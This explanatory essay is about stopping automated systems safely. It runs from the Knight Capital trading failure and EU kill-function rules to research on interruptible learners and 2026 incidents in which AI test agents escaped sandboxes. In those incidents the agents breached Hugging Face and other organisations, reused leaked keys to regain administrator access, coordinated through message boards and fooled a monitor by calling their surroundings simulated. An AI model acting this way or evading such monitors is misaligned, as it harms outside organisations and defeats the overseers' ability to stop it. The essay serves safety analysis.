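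*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the trouble to an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

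In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed installing the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

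Orders carrying the flag then reached the eighth server and started the old Power Peg code. Without its counter, the code kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version, often a sensible first response to a bad update, made things worse because that version contained the fault.

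Knight had a limit that could have stopped the router much sooner. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these positions built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about one second. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

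Stopping the router left all those positions in place. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. Under the settlement rules of the time, it still had to pay for the first group and deliver the second within three business days, and the price of every stock could move before then.

Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. A uniform 1% drop across the market would have cost it only about $3.5 million, because the two groups nearly cancelled out. Most of the loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, and it then had to reverse trades made at those distorted prices.

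The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. It also criticised the firm for learning too little from an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

### What a European kill function cancels

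The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. This emergency stop, called "kill functionality" in the regulation, has been required since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could not cancel only the bad orders.

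When firms asked whether they needed a single kill button, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they could combine switches and procedures, provided that one decision by the firm could withdraw all its orders. This makes sense for a firm with several trading systems, but procedures take time. At Knight's average rate, each extra minute would have added about 89,000 trades.

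The kill function covers orders that have not yet led to a trade. On its own it would have done little for Knight, whose problem was the trades already completed and the new orders still leaving the router. Other parts of the European Commission regulation deal better with these. Firms must ensure through testing that they can switch off an algorithm where necessary, and before using one they must limit the value and number of its orders and the positions it may build up. The position limit helps most because it restricts the positions a firm still holds after the halt.

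The EU also gave trading venues some of the enforcement. A companion regulation for exchanges and other trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, requires each venue to have its own kill function. The venue can use it when a firm is technically unable to delete its orders, when the venue finds erroneous duplicate orders, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the firm. The venue can also cut off a firm's access altogether. Venues must also have their members test "cancel on disconnect", which withdraws a firm's orders if its connection drops. This works like a heartbeat enforced by the venue and protects the market even when the firm's own computers have failed.

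Venues must raise alerts within five seconds, which is fast for a person, but at Knight's average rate the firm would have added about $12 million in unwanted positions in that time. The venue's automatic limits on order size and price act before a trade happens, but each of Knight's child orders might have looked ordinary on its own.

### Learning systems that people interrupt

Knight's router behaved the same way however often people intervened, but a *reinforcement learning* system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid them.

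In 2016 Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They called a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do, so it ends up acting as though it will never be interrupted again. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and people interrupt it when it rains by bringing it in.

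Suppose that fetching a box earns the robot 3 points and sorting one earns 2, and that people interrupt half of its trips, which then earn nothing. Two standard learning rules give different results. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

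Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that actually came next)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. An interruption replaces the robot's next action with a return indoors. Q-learning calculates the value of a trip outside from the best action available, even when an interruption replaces that action. With γ at 1, the estimate therefore stays at 3, and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa includes the forced returns in its calculation, so its estimate is 1.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including enough exploration, and modified Sarsa to make it safely interruptible too.

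The result is valuable, but it doesn't show that the forced action is safe, and it covers only interruptions that replace the learner's own actions. In 2017 El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the theory to several learners that share an environment. Interrupting one learner can distort what the others learn, unless they can detect the interruption and discard the affected experience. The proof for Q-learning also doesn't cover many of the methods that developers now use to train language models, because those methods learn from the actions the model actually took.

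Other researchers asked whether a capable system would interfere with its off switch. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to press the switch themselves or stop others from pressing it. Safe interruptibility removes one reason to resist shutdown by keeping past interruptions from biasing what a system learns, but a system that can plan ahead could still find other reasons.

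### When doing nothing is the wrong default

An agent can do harm without any interruption, for example by breaking a vase on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty should be large enough to make the agent walk round the vase, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. Choosing the baseline turned out to be difficult.

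| Baseline | The penalty compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase for a reward, then puts it back where it will break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | An agent driving a car pays no penalty for spilling coffee in it |

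The first baseline penalizes the agent for every irreversible change, even one that somebody else makes. The inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can end the penalty by letting the vase break.

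The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for each change, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue. A simple version would still miss delayed harm, because a vase is intact when the agent puts it on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures, one following the action and one without it, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

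They measured d by how many possible states of the world the agent could still bring about. A cruder measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Their measure, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over all possible states. If each vase can be intact or broken, breaking one permanently rules out half the possible arrangements, so the penalty is 0.5, and breaking two gives 0.75. Breaking ten already gives 0.999, so the measure still hardly distinguishes ten vases from a hundred.

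In tests on small grid worlds, combining relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided the bad behaviour Krakovna and colleagues had identified. They didn't claim to have solved the whole problem, and they gave the car in the table as a counterexample. On a winding road, skipping an action at almost any moment leads to a crash. So little is possible after a crash that spilling coffee would make no further difference, so the agent can spill it without penalty. They suggested "following the road" as a better default but noted that such a default is hard to define for every task. The UN rule for motorway systems defines one for a single task.

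In another case, only the agent can prevent the harm. Suppose a household robot turns on a stove and plans to watch it. In the imagined future where it does nothing further, the kitchen burns, so the robot is penalised for lighting the stove. This usefully discourages it from starting anything it can't safely abandon. But once the stove is on, the baseline of doing nothing leads to a fire. A related measure that Krakovna and colleagues discuss penalises any large change from the baseline, for better or worse, so it would also penalise the robot for turning the stove off. Relative reachability avoids this because it penalises only losses.

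Neither measure gives much weight to harm that appears long after the agent stops, because each step in the imagined future counts for less than the one before. If the discount is 1% a step, permanent damage that begins 100 steps after the agent stops counts for 37% of its full weight, and damage that begins after 500 steps counts for less than 1%. A designer who cares about this harm has to use a much smaller discount, which makes the comparison harder to compute.

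Later researchers tested the same idea in larger settings. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues applied a penalty based on stepwise inaction to SafeLife, a game whose patterns grow and change by themselves, and found that the agent did less collateral damage while still completing its tasks. The same year Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. To stop the agent from interfering with other people's actions, they still had to compare its results with those of a default policy, which a designer has to choose for each environment.

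## AI agents that keep acting, 2025 and 2026

A language model does nothing between requests. An agent keeps acting because a program repeatedly prompts the model for its next action, carries that action out with tools such as a web browser, and returns the result to the model. If somebody stops this loop, the model is only a file on a disk. It needs no cooling, sunlight or steering, so a halted agent seems to need less to stay safe than a shut-down reactor or a parked car.

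The trouble comes from what the agent did before the halt. With ordinary office tools, an agent can start other agents, schedule a job for Sunday night, create a password, send emails and change a customer's records, and the effects can continue or persist after its original loop stops.

### What outlasts a halt

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents for hacking skills when they escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes in unusual detail what remained after staff began to stop the agents.

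| What can outlast a halt | Timed default that might help | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Other running copies | A lease on computing power or tools | Removes them, if the copies can't renew the lease |
| Scheduled jobs | Expiring credentials, or renewed human approval of each job | Removes jobs that depend on either, and leaves the rest |
| Valid credentials | A short expiry time | Limits how long they work |
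| Messages already sent | Human approval or a delay before sending | Leaves them, but can limit how many go out |
| Changes to outside systems | A spending cap, or human approval that lapses | Leaves them, but can limit their size |

The best argument for a lease is that it also stops copies the operator has overlooked. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was off, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after it began, OpenAI shut down one more copy, which had been running with little traffic. If every copy had needed a 24-hour lease on computing power and OpenAI had stopped renewing leases on 19 July, the overlooked copy would have stopped by the next day, even if no one knew it existed.

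A scheduled job is harder to stop because the scheduler starts it, not the agent. If an agent schedules a nightly database clean-up using its own credentials, the job fails once those expire, but if the job uses the scheduler's credentials, it keeps running until somebody deletes it, unless a rule requires a person to reapprove it each week. In late June, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they installed small programs in an internal service and gained lasting control of it.

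Expiry dates limit an agent's access only if credentials expire soon and the agent cannot issue new ones. In July the agents obtained some access tokens that were valid for a year. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. With a key like that, an agent can replace each credential as it expires. A developer also cannot directly cancel credentials for outside services. For example, the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet that OpenAI could not cancel itself.

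A running agent can take over a halted agent's work by reading the messages it left. OpenAI's agents used an internal store of software as a message board to post requests, findings and stolen credentials for later agents. Responders eventually disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. A message to somebody outside the company is worse, because the sender can't delete it. Holding outgoing messages for ten minutes would give people a chance to cancel the most recent ones.

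Stopping an agent does least to reverse changes it has already made to outside systems. OpenAI's agents copied four private repositories of Hugging Face's code, and stopping the agents did not recover the copies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes another case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems.

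A spending cap would not have prevented this. The model needed a phone number to get an email address, and it tried several ways to find money for the number. When all of them failed, it used a free email service instead. Caps work well where the harm is financial, as at Knight Capital, but publishing a package is free.

A halt is therefore complete only when the last thing that can still act has stopped:

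T = max(T_copies, T_jobs, T_credentials)

Each term is the longest time that something of that kind can keep working after the halt command. A hypothetical agent might have a ten-minute lease on its tools, a scheduled job that needs weekly approval, and a credential that lasts 30 days. It could take up to 30 days to halt, and shortening the lease to one minute would make no difference. Engineers therefore have to look for the largest number for an agent, whereas for a spacecraft they look for the smallest, because the grace period ends when the first essential supply runs out. Messages and outside changes don't appear in the formula because they have no expiry time.

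### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team saw some of these messages around 26 May, along with unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

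The agents carried on until they overloaded the internal service late on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

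Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Contained | Disclosed |
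|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
| Three breaches during tests (Anthropic) | The earliest in April | 23 and 24 July | All hacking tests stopped on 23 July | To the organisations from 27 July, to the public on 30 July |
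| A fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | August | The run was already over | By 10 September |

The dates of two more incidents are less precise. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. The company knew about it in August and told the government in September. In September, Google confirmed a breach that dated from May.

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check 141,006 old test runs. An outside company had built the environments for all the runs involved and had left internet access open by mistake, although the model's instructions said there was none. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. According to a further assessment by Anthropic, staff later found the fourth case in transcripts that the first search had missed.

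These runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find the earliest of the three incidents found in its first review, roughly 60 times as long as the longest run. A halt command would have had no effect by then, because the agent had stopped by itself months before. The remaining work was to find out what the agent had taken or changed and to tell the people affected.

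### Eleven days of response, three days available

OpenAI published times to the minute for its incident, so we can check whether it met the basic condition that the grace period must exceed the response time. We can start timing from when the agents got back onto the internet.

| Event | Hours after 00:06 UTC on 8 July |
|---|---|
| Agents run their own code in an outside customer's application | 32 |
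| Hugging Face's production systems first give up confidential data | 77 |
| A monitoring alert reaches OpenAI | 276 |
| OpenAI starts to stop the runs | 282 |

People had about three days to act if the first unacceptable harm was the intrusion into Hugging Face, and they took nearly twelve days. If the misuse of the customer's application was already unacceptable, they had only 32 hours. Neither figure was a grace period in the strict sense, because nothing guaranteed that the agents would take that long to cause harm.

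Noticing the problem (t₁) took 98% of the response time. Staff began stopping runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July. But t₁ appears so large partly because the response is measured from 8 July. If it is measured from the first alert, on 27 June, the failure was in the diagnosis (t₂), because staff noticed the activity two weeks before the intrusion but misjudged how serious it was.

OpenAI has since shortened both steps. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false, or they should pause the activity.

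This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued despite doubt. It is weaker than a lease, though, because a person still has to pause the activity, and the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems in under an hour, too quickly for that response time.

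The only adequate response to harm that fast is to stop the action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using a classifier, a small program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, to do this during tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

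Monitors also have to detect unsafe behaviour. Anthropic ran several monitors over the records of its three previously reported incidents. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the record of what had happened, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on incidents it already knew about, so the results probably overstate the monitors' reliability.

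In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. This agent needed a way to give up, but safety plans for agents usually assume that a person wants to stop and the agent does not. Anthropic has built deliberately impossible training tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, but now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

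### The developers' pauses as safe states

Between July and September 2026, both companies paused some of their own work until they could do it more safely. Several of the pauses involved the reinforcement learning stage of a model's training. The companies decided the scope and exit conditions as they went along, because nobody had specified the pauses in advance, the way a spacecraft's designers specify safe mode.

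| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Needed to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs without those abilities | A limited route reopened fairly quickly; many runs were still off on 18 August | Stronger isolation, checked run by run |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Work on securing and attacking the test environments | Two weeks | Safer environments and wider monitoring |
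| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Still on hold on 18 August | Evidence of good behaviour from the smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Agents attacking the company's own defences, as a test | Until 1 October | Tighter security and no internet access |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Checks of earlier test records | Running again by 31 August | Blocking monitors, better isolation and rules for outside testers |
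| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | A similar monitor, and in some cases a manual review |

A paused training run is a very good safe state. The model's saved weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can sit in storage for years without acting on anything. With a grace period this long, response time hardly matters. Someone could still steal or load the weights, so OpenAI moved those of the models involved into restricted storage. Expense and delay limit the use of a pause, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

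Developers can also undo training more fully than they can undo an agent's actions in the outside world. In February 2026 Anthropic saw that a model was learning to fool its training process, so it went back to a copy saved three days earlier and corrected the training tasks. The lost work cost money, but the restored copy kept nothing the model had learned in those three days. Hugging Face could not return to its position on 10 July, because the agents already had its code.

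The decision to resume is the weak point. OpenAI's shortest pause, from 5 to 7 July, ended before the people in charge of incidents understood that the agents had been working together through the message board. The company had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found another within a day. SOHO's controllers made a similar mistake in 1998, when they began a recovery before working out what was wrong.

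OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It then ran a tougher test, in which teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

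On 22 October, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

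By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these cases in a review that began after the July incident, so some of the organisations may have learned of the activity months after it happened.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a *high-risk* AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act qualifies this requirement with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". High-risk systems include those that help run power grids, select job applicants or operate medical devices.

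The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. It doesn't specify how long the state must last, which hazards it must withstand, how quickly the system must halt or how much of it must halt. A supplier could argue that a button which ends the agent's main loop is enough, even if scheduled jobs keep running and credentials stay valid. To close that gap, a regulator could ask each supplier for the value of T in the formula above, with evidence for each term, and for a list of the effects that nobody can reverse. Technical standards could require the same information without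 a change in the law.

Article 14 would probably not have covered the breaches at Hugging Face and during Anthropic's tests, whatever its start date. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both companies were testing models in what they took to be closed environments. Lawyers would have to settle whether a closed test that leaks onto the internet becomes a test in real-world conditions, a case the Act's drafters seem unlikely to have considered.

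### Whether layered shutdown would work

Axios points out that a large AI system has no single off switch because it runs on many computers at once. Companies therefore rely on layers of controls. One monitors for suspicious behaviour, another blocks or pauses the agent, and another takes away what it needs to continue.

Salesforce, a business software company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which works on the last of these. An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Salesforce, the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The design is sound in one respect, because the block is outside the agent, as fencing tokens are. But it presumably can't block a credential the agent has found elsewhere, like the 14 that OpenAI's agents found.

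A 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, would make advanced AI chips run only with a valid licence, in effect leasing computing power. When a licence lapsed, even copies of an AI agent that nobody knew about would stop. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need protection against determined tampering, and every country with such chips would have to take part.

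The general case for layers is that safety doesn't have to come from the agent. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with people in dangerous jobs. Engineers treat human error as unavoidable and design the surrounding system to catch it, and the paper argues for doing the same with agents. It suggests measures such as narrow interfaces that limit what an agent can request, a second agent that looks for dangerous plans, and a check before each action of what would happen if that action failed.

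They also identify a weakness in this approach, which is that an agent may accept that a rule forbids an action, then rephrase the action until it gets past the rule. Anthropic saw a mild form of this. Auto mode, a safeguard in one of its products, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions during the package incident. In a small number of reruns, the model often responded to a denial by trying something similar. The changes were simple and the safeguard usually blocked them too, so Anthropic expects it would have stopped the attack. Auto mode would have denied only 7% of another model's actions when that model broke into a real company. This seems to be partly because those actions resembled an ordinary exercise.

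Layers multiply safety only if they fail independently. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one of its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts at each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Since it caught at least 8 of the 40 on any attempt, its chance of success was at least one in five. If that chance had been the same for every attack and every attempt independent, ten attempts would have missed at most

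(1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of the attacks. They missed 50%. Running the same monitor ten times therefore adds much less protection than the simple sum suggests, because an attack that fools it once tends to fool it again. Different kinds of monitor should do better, although a model's written reasoning might mislead several of them in the same way.

Doubters think a capable enough system would deliberately defeat the safety layers. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that agents with superhuman planning skills could disable kill switches, recognise tests and behave well in them, or act harmlessly until a date when they are already in wide use. In laboratory experiments since 2025, some models have sometimes interfered with their shutdown mechanism, at rates that depended heavily on how researchers worded the instructions.

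Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow T. This is a lease measured in actions instead of minutes. Its advantage is that anyone can count an agent's actions, even though its effects on the world can't be fully observed.

It is hard to show that the risk is very low. After n runs without a catastrophe, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the catastrophe rate at about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a catastrophe, and the count starts again with each new model. A limit on each agent would also have done less to stop the Hugging Face intrusion than the intrusion's length suggests, because the work passed through many agents and each could start from what others had posted. The limit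 would have to apply to the whole group, which is hard to enforce when the developer doesn't know that the agents are a group.

The July incident partly supports the doubters. On 19 July the agents obtained many credentials, including those for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to stop the tool from detecting them, and the tool had already sent its alert. But an agent that can reach the monitor, or the service that issues leases, can in principle defeat it. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and now wants overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

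Layered shutdown looks workable for agents like those of 2026. They pursued their immediate tasks, and their developers stopped them once somebody looked at what they were doing. There is no comparable evidence about systems that plan to avoid being stopped, and it cannot be obtained by testing today's models. The case for putting leases in hardware or under a separate organisation's control is therefore stronger than current incidents alone would justify, because an agent would have the most difficulty reaching those layers.

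### When the halt itself does harm

Halting an agent is more disruptive when people have come to depend on it than when it is only being tested. Customers in cybersecurity and technology objected when Anthropic suspended its latest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Earlier that month the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. A business that uses a model to look for weaknesses in its network has fewer defences while the model is off, while attackers who use another supplier's model are unaffected.

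Stopping a shared service can disrupt health care even when no AI is involved. On 24 April 2026 a fault at Services Australia, a government agency, kept users of clinic software from checking patients' identity numbers. MediRecords' *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026), an incident notice from one software supplier, reports that national health records, electronic prescriptions and Medicare claims stopped working as a result. The fault lasted at least three hours, and the clinics could do nothing to repair it.

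Halting an agent in the same position would interrupt its work and also leave a backlog. Suppose an agent checks 600 prescriptions an hour for a group of hospitals, and pharmacists can check 200 an hour by hand. A four-hour halt leaves 1,600 prescriptions waiting. If the agent can handle 800 an hour after it restarts, and 600 new ones keep arriving, it clears the backlog at 200 an hour and needs another eight hours to catch up, so the halt disrupts care for twelve hours in total.

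| Pharmacists can check by hand | Backlog after a four-hour halt | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 an hour | 1,600 | 8 hours |
| 400 an hour | 800 | 4 hours |
| 600 an hour | None | None |

A hospital's grace period is the time until a late prescription harms a patient, which for some drugs is less than an hour. Staff who can take over by hand are the first stage of support, so they have to be ready before anyone halts the agent. That gets harder if the agent works well for years, because the hospital has little reason to keep pharmacists for work they never do. If many hospitals use the same model, halting it also means they all need staff at once, just as many Waymo cars needed remote operators at once during the San Francisco power cut.

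A hospital can make a halt less disruptive by withdrawing an agent's permissions in steps. It might first stop the agent from changing records or sending orders, but let it keep displaying information and flagging dangerous drug combinations for a pharmacist to review. This resembles the insulin pump that falls back to a fixed basal rate when it loses its sensor. The approach suits an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but not one that is working against the hospital, since false information on a screen can also hurt a patient. Whoever orders the halt needs to know which kind of agent it is, and OpenAI's staff misjudged this on 27 June even though they had the records.
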